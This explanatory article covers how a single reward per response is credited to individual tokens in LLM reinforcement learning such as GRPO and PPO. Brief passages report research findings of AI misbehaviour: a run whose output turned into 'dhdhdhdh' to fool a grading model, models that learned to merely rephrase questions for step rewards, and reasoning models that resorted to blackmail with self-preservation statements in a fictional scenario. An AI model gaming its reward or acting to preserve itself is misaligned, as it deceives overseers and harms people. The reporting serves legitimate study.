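# Which tokens get the credit when a language model is rewarded per response

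## How a language model learns from one score per response

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training. By then the model has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and it has usually practised on example answers. During reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and each one typically gets a single score. Training uses that score to make all the words in the answer more likely or all of them less likely.

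Chatbots also have verbal habits, such as closing with "I hope this helps" or adding unrequested disclaimers. One suspected cause is that these phrases appear in answers that scored well for other reasons and get some of the credit. To judge whether this is right, we need to know how the score for a whole response affects each word in it.

### A response as a chain of choices

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the text reaches a length limit or the model produces a special token that marks the end. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives "The capital of the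 United States is" as a typical opening for a model to continue. A chat works the same way, except that software first wraps the user's question in markers that show who is speaking.

In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, as defined in Zhang's (2026) survey of the field, *From Reasoning to Agentic*. The policy is the model, seen as a rule for choosing actions. A rollout is one complete response that the model samples during training, or one complete run if the model is working as an agent with tools.

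A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token, and the training formula below depends on this.

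### Where the score comes from

For tasks with no answer key, such as writing a condolence letter, the scorer is usually a reward model, which is a language model trained to output one number per response. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or another AI mark the better one, and train the model so that the preferred response tends to get the higher number. In the standard version, if two responses score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means about an 88% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change the predictions, since they depend only on the gaps.

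In mathematics and programming, a simple program can score responses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is a reward of 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described training on automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage of 2025, in a year-end review that Willison (2025) quoted.

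Developers can also prompt an existing language model to grade the response. A grading model covers more kinds of task than an answer checker, but it is easier to fool. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy recalled a training run in which the reward suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly but turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that happened to get full marks from the grading model.

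All of these scorers, used this way, produce a response-level reward, which is one number for the whole text. A token-level reward would be a separate score or weight for each token. Process rewards, which score intermediate steps, lie in between. Most training software works token by token, so it has to place the single number somewhere in the sequence. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual convention, which assigns the scorer's entire reward to the end token and none to the earlier tokens.

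The final score affects training on every token, not only the last, because the algorithm credits each token with all the reward that arrives from that point onward. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) explains that every reward before the last is zero and the final reward is not discounted, so this total equals the final score at every position.

### The update

Training is meant to raise the average score of the model's responses. It changes only how likely the model is to produce each response, and the scorer stays fixed. Lambert derives the resulting rule in a few steps, roughly as follows.

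The average score is a sum over every possible response, each contributing its probability times its score. To raise it, one asks how a small change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) would change each of those probabilities. Nobody can run through all possible responses, but a piece of calculus helps: the gradient of a probability, meaning the direction of steepest increase, equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The impossible sum thereby becomes an average over responses that the model actually samples, and a handful of samples gives an estimate of it. Finally, the logarithm of the response's probability splits into one term per token. The update from one sampled response is then

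$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R - b)\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

θ stands for the model's weights, x for the prompt, y_t for the token at position t, and y_<t for the tokens before it. Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make y_t more likely at position t. R is the response's score, and b is the baseline, an estimate of the score one would expect anyway.

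Suppose a reward model scores every response to some prompt between 6 and 8. Without a baseline, the update would raise the probability of even the worst response, only a little less than that of the best. With a baseline of b = 7, a response that scores 8 gets +1 and one that scores 6 gets −1. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the token the model chose. This algorithm, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

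The factor (R − b) is outside the sum and does not depend on t, so the same number multiplies the gradient of every token in the response, whether the token is a digit of the answer, a comma or part of a polite sign-off. That multiplier is the token's credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls it the gradient coefficient and uses it to compare training methods. When a model imitates a human-written answer, the coefficient is 1 for every token. Reinforcement learning on response-level scores replaces the 1 with a number that can be large, small or negative but is still the same for every token in the response.

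Tokens that get equal credit can still change by different amounts. The push on a token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. A token at 99% gets a push of 0.01 per unit of credit, while a token at 20% gets 0.8. The update therefore acts mostly where the model could easily have produced something else, such as a polite closing that it adds half the time.

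Karpathy explained in the interview with Patel that the model tries a problem many times, someone checks the answers, and "every single token gets upweighted" in the attempts that got it right, including the wrong turns. Conversely, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Summation* that a wrong final answer lowers the probability of all the steps that led to it, even though some of them may have been good.

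A very large number of tokens can share one score. According to Zhang, a response to a grade-school mathematics problem is about 500 tokens long, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 competition. In one set-up for training software agents, a run averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns.

The formula is still a correct, though noisy, estimate of how to raise the average score. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it is legitimate to score whole responses while optimising token by token. It concludes that the token-by-token objective approximates the response-level one well as long as the model has not moved far from the version that produced the samples.

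### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The formula leaves open where the baseline comes from. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a popular answer called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model produces several responses to one prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

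The advantage of a choice is the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it. GRPO estimates this for the response as a whole and assigns the same estimate to every token.

For example, suppose a model samples eight responses to the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" Four correctly answer 408 and score 1, and the other four are wrong and score 0. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Every token gets the advantage of the response it belongs to.

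As *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes, with right-or-wrong scoring these numbers depend only on the fraction of the group that is correct. For a group of eight they work out like this:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Credit for each token of a correct response | Credit for each token of a wrong response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
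| 8 | 0 | (none) |

Training reinforces a successful response strongly when success is rare in its group, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every response succeeds. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rather than eight, which gives a steadier average, but every token in a response still receives the same credit.

The original version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token has less influence on the update in a longer response. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point. This penalty differs from token to token, but it carries no information about which tokens helped the score. Lambert notes that many recent projects on reasoning models switch it off.

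Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO, limits the size of each update and usually trains a critic alongside the model. The critic learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, so its baseline can change from token to token. PPO limits updates by clipping, which GRPO borrowed. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction.

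An example in Lambert's book shows how a critic changes the credit each token gets. Two responses score 3 and 1, so the baseline is 2. Without a critic, each of the four tokens in the better response gets a credit of 1. With a critic, they might get 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5. The scorer still gives only one number per response, and the variation comes from the critic's predictions.

Many developers do without finer credit. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons. The critic adds memory and computation because it is typically about as large as the model being trained, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, say that reliable critics are inherently difficult, if not impossible, to build in a general and scalable way. Ahmadian and colleagues found that treating the entire response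 as a single action preserved performance when training on human preferences.

### The credit assignment problem

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described this difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem, in his 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but the result depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

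Minsky also considered dividing the credit equally, so that if a task involved a million decisions, each would receive a millionth of it. Minsky thought this works in machines whose parts are sufficiently independent of one another, but that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. The paper's example is a program by Richard Friedberg that tried to learn to write 64-instruction programs. Whenever a program worked, Friedberg's system reinforced each instruction in its fixed location. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky explained the failure by arguing that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

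Response-level reward closely resembles Friedberg's scheme, with tokens in place of instructions. It probably works partly because a language model starts out highly competent, whereas Friedberg's system began with random programs. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this competence leaves only a few plausible tokens at each step, which keeps the noise manageable. The model also learns each token's probability given everything before it, while Friedberg's system treated each location more or less independently. Zhang considers giving every token the same credit crude but says it works for shorter responses.

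"Works" there means that scores go up, which can happen even if the model also learns a good deal that is irrelevant to the task. Suppose that three of the four correct responses to "What is 17 × 24?" end with "I hope this helps", and so does one of the wrong ones. The phrase played no part in the multiplication, but its tokens still receive +1 three times and −1 once. With another eight samples, the split might easily go the other way. What happens to the phrase over thousands of such updates depends on whether these pushes even out, and on whether the scorer ignores the phrase, as a program that only checks for 408 would.

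## What it means for a token to earn its reward

In the group of eight answers to "What is 17 × 24?", the tokens of "I hope this helps" received +1 three times and −1 once. To judge whether they earned any of these rewards, we have to compare each response with other ways it could have continued from the point where the phrase begins.

### Comparing a token with an alternative

Stop a response just before some token. Let the model write that token and finish the response many times over, and average the scores. Then go back, put a different token in its place, and do the same. The difference between the two averages is what the token earned:

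$$\text{earned credit} = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a']$$

Here s is the prompt plus the text so far, a is the token, a′ is a stated alternative and R is the final score. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) estimates this quantity by averaging over a few sampled continuations after a and a few after a′. Because the model resamples everything after the token, the token gets credit for the good text it tends to lead to, but not for good text that followed by chance.

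Suppose a model working on a problem reaches a point where it might write "Wait" or "So". If 70% of the continuations after "Wait" end in a correct answer and 50% of those after "So" do, "Wait" has earned 0.2 relative to "So". A token gets unearned credit when training makes it more likely even though it doesn't raise the expected score.

Not everyone defines credit this way. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that researchers agree informally that credit is an action's influence on an outcome, but have not settled on a formal definition. In one of its examples, only the agent's first move affects whether it gets the reward. Later moves in a successful run earn no credit under the definition above, because any other moves would have led to the same reward.

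The contrast is closely related to the advantage, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write as Q(s, a) − V(s), the expected reward after the choice minus the expected reward before it. Here the alternative is the policy's default behaviour: whatever the model would normally write, including the token itself. If the model gives the token probability p, a little algebra yields

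advantage = (1 − p) × (expected score with the token − expected score with the other tokens)

If the model writes "Wait" 10% of the time and "So" otherwise, V is 0.52 and the advantage of "Wait" is 0.18. If training raises the probability of "Wait" to 90%, V becomes 0.68 and the advantage falls to 0.02, although the expected reward after "Wait" is still 0.2 higher than after "So". By this measure, a useful token gets very little credit when the model already chooses it most of the time.

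### What the answer depends on

We can say how much a token earned only after specifying what we are comparing it with and how the response is scored. Suppose the model has written "17 × 24 =" and continues with "408". Compared with "418", this earns nearly the full point, but not all of it, because the model might have corrected the mistake later. Compared with "four hundred and eight", it earns nothing if the program that checks the answer accepts number words, and nearly the full point if the program accepts only digits.

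A step's score also depends on which model finishes the text. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls this model the prover. In the paper's illustration, a strong prover solves the problem after either a correct or an incorrect step, so both steps score 0.0. A better-matched prover succeeds only after the correct step.

One way to get a stronger prover is to give a model K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Say the model succeeds 20% of the time after step A and 5% of the time after step B:

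| Attempts allowed | Success after A | Success after B | Earned by A relative to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The steps are the same in every row, but A's credit goes from modest to large to almost nothing.

The reward should measure how much a step changes the chance of success, not the chance itself. A step that only restates the question doesn't change a capable prover's chance of success, so it earns zero. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, the trained models only rephrased the question.

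The model being trained is the right prover for judging updates in ordinary training, because its own later tokens determine its score. The credit a token earns changes as the model changes, so a reminder to carry a digit may earn a lot of credit early in training and none later.

### What data can reveal the contrast

Zhang proves that if an experimenter restores the same state before each of two options, then continues and scores both by the same rules, the average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of the contrast under those rules. Both options must be possible in that state. For an agent, the state includes the visible text as well as files, web pages and anything else that affects what happens next.

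Logged text, by contrast, may not reveal even whether a choice helped or hurt. Zhang shows this with an abstract example involving one hidden variable, which we can make concrete. An agent uses tool A when a server is in mode 1 and tool B when it is in mode 0. The modes are equally common, the log doesn't record them, and every run succeeds with a score of 1. At least two different worlds would produce this log:

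| Server mode | Tool used | Score | Score with the other tool, world 1 | Score with the other tool, world 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, tool A always works and tool B works only in mode 0. Choosing A instead of B adds 1 to the reward in mode 1 and nothing in mode 0, so A earns +1/2 on average. In world 2, B always works and A works only in mode 1, so A earns −1/2. Both worlds produce exactly the same logs, so more log entries wouldn't show which world is the real one, but resetting the server and trying both tools would.

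A single response from a chatbot is an easier case. The choice of each token is random given the text so far, so a hidden fact is unlikely to influence both the choice and the score. But logs rarely contain two continuations of the same partial response. The responses in a GRPO group share a prompt and then diverge, so comparing those that contain a phrase with those that don't also compares everything else that differs between them.

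Restoring the state is difficult, even for a single response. Most methods feed the text generated so far into the model as a new prompt. This gives slightly different internal numbers from the original run, because rounding depends on how the computer groups its sums. Matteson tested the effect on three models solving grade-school mathematics problems, at tokens where the model had been nearly undecided between two options. Repeating an identical procedure changed the sign of 9–23% of the estimates (counting changes to or from zero, and leaving out estimates that were zero throughout). Feeding the text back in raised this rate by another 14–28 percentage points. The errors roughly cancelled when averaged over many tokens, and they vanished with software that fixes the order of the arithmetic.

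The main test used only four continuations on each side. If a model succeeds about half the time, each side needs around 800 continuations for a contrast of 0.05 to be twice its standard error. Any claim that a particular token earned a little credit in a single response is therefore doubtful.

### Causing a high score, accompanying one, and improving the response

Three of the four responses to "What is 17 × 24?" that ended with "I hope this helps" were correct, compared with one of the four without it. The average scores differ by 0.5, but the phrase earned none of the reward, because the model had already written its answer before the phrase and the checking program ignored the phrase.

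In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) built a case of this kind to test ways of measuring what a reward model responds to. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model gave reviews with errors lower scores, so a plain comparison of averages made it look as if beginning with a vowel lowered the score. The same problem can affect estimates of "length bias", the tendency to score long responses higher. For several leading reward models, plain comparisons suggested a much stronger length bias than a causal estimate did, and Reber and colleagues conclude that the bias may be mainly an artefact of the comparison.

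A token can also raise the score without making the response better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) divides the attributes of an answer into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which don't but may still affect a reward model's score. Scorer bias is a preference for spurious attributes. To detect it, we need a standard of quality other than the scorer, such as careful human judgement of whether the response helped the reader.

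Unearned credit and scorer bias can both leave a model with a pointless phrase, but they need different fixes. Credit is unearned when training rewards the phrase even though it didn't raise the score, and dividing credit more accurately would help. If the scorer is biased, the phrase did raise the score, so dividing credit more accurately would direct the reward to it more precisely.

### Deleting a phrase and barring it

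One way to test what a phrase contributes is to delete it from a finished response and score the remaining text. Another is to go back to the point where the phrase began, bar the model from writing it, and let the model generate the rest anew.

Deletion shows how the words themselves affect the score when the rest of the response is held fixed. This is a good way to look for scorer bias, but only if the edit changes nothing else. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite responses to change a single attribute, and found that it also corrected typing errors without being asked. One review with errors went from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant. A second rewrite, which restored the opening vowel, also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect for the opening letter, zero, because the errors are gone from both.

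Barring the phrase also captures its effect on what the model writes next, so it comes closer to the definition of earned credit. The two kinds of test can give different results. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of finding the important segments of a chain of reasoning. Scores from leaving out one segment at a time closely tracked a measure of how sensitive the model's output was to each segment. The paper's own credit estimates, which also use the reference solution, were closest to the results of sampling new continuations.

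An idea removed from a model's reasoning may return a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, met this problem in a fictional scenario where reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. When they replaced a sentence only where it first occurred, all types of sentence looked about equally important. They then resampled repeatedly until the sentence's content stayed out of the whole continuation. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds, with almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more effect.

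Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences changed the outcome much less than having the model generate sentences with the same meaning. The models often ignored the inserted text or quickly overrode it. Comparing a model's tokens with an alternative it would never have written is therefore a poor way to judge how much those tokens contributed to the reward.

### Hard cases

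Suppose a model writes "let me check that" and then does a real check. If a program scores only the final answer, deleting the phrase from the finished response doesn't change the reward, but preventing the model from writing it may change the reward a lot if the model then skips the check. Say the chance of a correct answer is 60% before the phrase, 80% after it, 95% once the check finds and fixes an error, and 100% with the final answer. The advantages of these three steps are the increases in that chance, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.4. Response-level credit with a baseline of 0.6 would give every token 0.4. If a real check followed the phrase only half the time, the phrase would earn 0.1 and starting the check another 0.1. If the model would have checked its work anyway, the phrase would earn nothing.

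In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) give some reason to take such phrases seriously. They studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, sampling 100 continuations at each sentence. When they made the model answer immediately, sentences containing calculations mattered most. When they let it keep reasoning, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty mattered most, including backtracking sentences that begin with "Wait". But their measure shows how far a sentence shifts the distribution of answers, not whether the shift is towards the correct one, so it isn't yet a measure of earned credit.

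Suppose a reward model adds half a point to any response that includes "please consult a professional", even one about boiling an egg. The disclaimer earns half a point relative to leaving it out, so training is right to reinforce it if the aim is a higher score, and the fault lies in the reward model. If the disclaimer comes last, deleting it and rescoring the response measures its effect directly. A disclaimer at the start may also make the rest of the response more cautious, and measuring that effect requires regenerating the rest without it.

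Suppose that in a failed answer, the model writes down the right equation, which raises its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, and then makes an arithmetic slip that reduces it to zero. The equation earned +0.2 and the slip −0.5, but response-level credit with a baseline of 0.3 gives both −0.3. If the model could never have finished the problem even with the right equation, though, the equation earned nothing, despite being correct. Conversely, Setlur and colleagues point out that a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to reach the answer.

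The definition is least satisfying when either of two steps would have been enough. Suppose a model makes an error and then runs two checks, either of which would have caught it alone. Removing one check leaves the answer correct, so neither seems to have earned any reward, even though removing both would have made the answer wrong.

The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, handles this by adding the steps one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each step contributes. Whichever check comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets 1/2. Zhang notes that only this way of dividing credit meets a standard set of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total reward, equal contributors get equal shares, and a step that never contributes gets nothing. An exact calculation is impractical for long responses because it has to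 score every combination of steps, and 20 steps have more than a million combinations. Someone also has to decide what a response with missing steps looks like, which again means choosing between deleting and regenerating.

A fair division of credit also doesn't quite suit training. If the second check is certain to happen, making the first more likely won't raise the expected score, even if it seems fair to give the first check half the credit. The contrast is therefore better for deciding which tokens to reinforce, while the Shapley value is better for explaining a result afterward.

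## Why credit for irrelevant tokens cancels on average

In the eight responses to "What is 17 × 24?", the credits for "I hope this helps" add up to 3 − 1 = +2. The update therefore seems likely to make the phrase more common, even though it had nothing to do with the multiplication.

But this tally leaves out the four responses that ended without the phrase. In those, the model stopped where it could have added the phrase, and the update changes the probability of stopping too. The probabilities of stopping and of adding the phrase must add up to 1, so when one rises the other falls. Rewarding a correct response that ends without the phrase therefore makes the phrase less likely, and penalising a wrong one makes the phrase more likely.

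### Counting all eight responses

We can treat the phrase as a single yes-or-no choice that the model makes with probability p. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule for the push on a token's raw score: credit × (1 − p) if the model chose the token, and −credit × p if it chose something else. For a yes-or-no choice, the same expressions give the push on the phrase's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

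Suppose the model adds the phrase 75% of the time after correct reasoning and 25% of the time after wrong reasoning, say because muddled working tends to end abruptly. The group of eight then has exactly the expected mix:

| Response | Number | Credit | Push from each | Total push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with the phrase | 3 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Correct, without it | 1 | +1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
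| Wrong, with the phrase | 1 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Wrong, without it | 3 | −1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |

The true push is therefore

$$[3(0.25) - 1(0.75)] - [1(0.75) - 3(0.25)] = 0$$

The pushes on the phrase's probability cancel among the correct responses and, separately, among the wrong ones. The phrase correlates with success only because of the reasoning before it. Given that reasoning, adding the phrase is no better than leaving it out, so on average the update makes the phrase neither more nor less likely.

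Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also derive the simple tally in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*. They multiply the number of times a token appears in correct responses by the credit each one receives, do the same for wrong responses, and add the two. Their derivation sums only over responses that contain the token. They call the result a toy model for qualitative patterns and use it to explain why models grow more confident towards the end of a correct solution. For a sign-off, their rule would give +2, but the correct value is 0.

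### The general argument

The example is a case of a general result with a short proof. In any state s, the model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1, whatever its weights are. If the weights change, the changes in those probabilities must add up to zero. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, 1 \;=\; 0$$

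The left-hand side is the average log-probability gradient over the tokens that the model might sample in that state. If the choice of token there has no effect on the score, the credit is independent of the token, though it may still be high or low depending on the rest of the response. The average push is then the average credit times the average gradient, so it is zero because the average gradient is zero.

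*Extra Material*, part of OpenAI's Spinning Up course on reinforcement learning, calls this result the expected grad-log-prob (EGLP) lemma and uses it to prove that an action gets no credit, on average, for rewards that came before it. A sign-off after the final answer is much like such an action, because the score is already settled by then.

The gradient in the proof covers all of the model's weights, so the average push can't affect the phrase indirectly through weights shared with other text. The proof doesn't need a baseline, which only makes the updates less noisy. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes no difference either.

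The proof requires that the credit not depend on the token. A scorer that gives higher rewards to responses containing a phrase violates this condition, and clipping and dividing by the length of the response can violate it too. The credit also cancels only on average, so chance can still make a phrase more or less likely in practice.

For tokens that do affect the score, the same algebra gives an average push on the raw score of p times the token's advantage. So on average, a shared score pushes each token up or down according to the sign of its advantage. For example, the correct equation had an advantage of +0.2 but got a credit of −0.3 because an arithmetic slip followed it. Over many responses that continue from that equation, half succeed and give it a credit of +0.7, and half fail and give it −0.3. Its average credit is +0.2, which equals its advantage.

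### An accurate average from crude samples

He, Xia and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into a theorem in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. Suppose each token has a true reward that nobody can observe, and the response's score is the sum of these rewards. Training on the score alone then gives an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average, of the gradient that the true token rewards would have given.

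The proof starts from the usual rule that a token gets credit for the rewards from that point onward. The rewards of earlier tokens are already fixed when the model chooses a token, so adding them to that token's credit changes nothing on average. With them added, the token's credit is the whole score. How the reward is spread over the tokens therefore doesn't matter, and the usual convention of putting all of it on the last token is harmless.

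He and colleagues admit that it is "sort of counter-intuitive" for identical weights at every token to achieve this. They conclude that GRPO and similar methods are capable of "token-level modeling", but they define that capability as having an unbiased gradient, regardless of how many samples a usable estimate takes. They note "an apparent margin of error" in judging a token by a single finished response. They also expect a baseline that changes from token to token, like the one from PPO's critic, to give smoother updates than GRPO's single baseline for the whole response.

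Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, find a "fundamental credit assignment failure" in the same algorithm. They prove, in their uniform-credit theorem, that every token in a response gets the same credit if the reward arrives only at the end and is not discounted. GRPO can therefore distinguish good responses from bad ones, but it can't identify which tokens made a response good. If a response succeeds because of one step in the middle, the update gives the preamble and the filler as much credit as that step.

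Both theorems are correct. The uniform-credit theorem describes the credit within one sampled response, while the theorem of He and colleagues describes the average credit over all the responses the model might have sampled. Mishra and colleagues use the zero-average result to show that subtracting a baseline introduces no bias. Their remark about filler is true of a single successful response, but it does not imply that GRPO steadily favours filler.

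The push from a single group of responses can differ a lot from the average. In the example, the model adds the phrase to correct responses 75% of the time. If k of the four correct responses contain it, their total push on the phrase is k − 3. The probability is 32% that this is +1, 42% that it is zero, and 26% that it is −1 or lower. The average is zero, but 58% of such groups still make the phrase more or less likely.

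Mishra and colleagues also measured how many directions the weight updates span. GRPO multiplies each response's total gradient by a single number, so a group of eight responses supplies at most eight directions. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with groups of two, four and eight responses, the gradients had an effective rank of about 2 each time, meaning that most of the movement was along about two directions. They suggest that this favours learning whole templates over learning which step matters. That may be so, but a correct average gradient could also lie along only a few directions, so the measurement doesn't show that irrelevant tokens gain.

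### How the responses in a batch affect one another

Some of the credit for irrelevant tokens cancels within a single batch. This matters if training uses only eight responses at a time, because canceling on average over all possible responses is then of limited help.

The simplest case is a shared opening. If three responses begin with the same sentence, the model was in the same state at each token of that sentence, so the three credits act on the same choices. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that this is equivalent to giving those tokens the mean score of the responses that share them. In one example, three responses with a common opening score 1, 0 and 0, while the whole group averages 0.42. The opening gets a credit of −0.22 even in the response that scored 1, because the three responses average 0.33, which is below the group average. The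 proof assumes one update per batch and a version of GRPO that weights all tokens equally, regardless of response length.

Shared openings are very common. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of six responses, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap. But a single shared token counts as overlap, and responses usually diverge long before a closing phrase. Any cancellation for "I hope this helps" within one batch therefore has to occur across states that are similar but not identical.

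Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, studied this more general case. They trained three Qwen models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems scored as right or wrong, and compared the probability of every sampled token before and after a single GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their own credit, becoming less likely in correct responses or more likely in wrong ones. Correct and wrong responses had very similar shares of rising and falling tokens, and the changes were similar in size.

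To explain this, Cheng and colleagues work out how a small update changes the log-probability of one token, j, in a batch of N tokens:

$$\Delta \log p_j \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{N}\Big( A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle \Big)$$

Here η is the step size, A_j is token j's credit and g_j is the gradient of its log-probability. The first term is the effect of the token's own credit, which always has the same sign as that credit. The sum is the effect of all the other tokens. The inner product ⟨g_j, g_k⟩ measures how much the gradients of tokens j and k overlap. If it is positive, making token k more likely also makes token j more likely. When enough of the overlapping tokens have the opposite credit, their combined effect outweighs the effect of token j's own credit.

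Calculating these overlaps for the whole model takes a lot of compute, so Cheng and colleagues approximate them with the model's last layer. The overlap is then the product of two factors, the similarity of the model's internal states at the two positions and a term that depends on the predicted probabilities. If both positions hold the same token, with probabilities p_j and p_k, the second factor is roughly (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k), which is 0.64 when both probabilities are 20% and 0.0001 when both are 99%. If the tokens differ, it is usually close to zero. Uncertain uses of "Wait" in other responses should therefore be the main influence on an uncertain "Wait" in one response.

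The approximation is rough, since updating only the last layer moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as updating the whole model. The masking test is better evidence because it also used full updates. Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from the training batch and checked whether leaving them in would have raised a given token's probability more. Randomly selected tokens helped in about 50% of cases. Uncertain uses of the same token helped in 75% and raised its probability by about 3% on average. Tokens that met only one of these two conditions helped in 66% or 43% of cases, depending on the condition. These updates used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam's first step depends little on the size of the gradients.

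### Which tokens keep their credit

Under Cheng and colleagues' cancellation hypothesis, these interactions turn one score per response into hidden token-level credit. Tokens common to successes and failures receive opposing updates that largely cancel, while tokens more specific to successes keep a positive update. The credits in a GRPO group add up to zero, so the effect of anything all the responses share equally cancels out.

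The hypothesis needs careful reading because the sign-off in the example is three times as common in successes as in failures. Counting only the responses that contain the phrase would leave it with a positive push. But the underlying formula also counts responses without the phrase, which push against it and bring the total to zero. The overlap between different tokens is not negligible here because adding the phrase and stopping are alternatives at the same position. When the phrase has a 75% probability, the probability factor for that pair is −0.375.

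Cheng and colleagues tested what incorrect responses contribute by comparing an ordinary GRPO update with one that used only the correct responses, starting from the same weights and the same batch. The update from correct responses alone mainly boosted formatting and template tokens, such as symbols and determiners. Including the incorrect responses shifted more of the boost to nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that connect steps of reasoning.

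Training on successes alone wouldn't necessarily favour formatting in the long run. Correct responses get positive credit and wrong ones get zero, but this credit is still independent of an irrelevant token, so the average push on that token is still zero. The experiment, however, measured the effect of a single step on the same responses used to compute it. With no negative credit in the batch, tokens that happened to be in the successes mostly become more likely, and any correction has to come from later batches. Including the failures makes much of that correction happen in the same batch.

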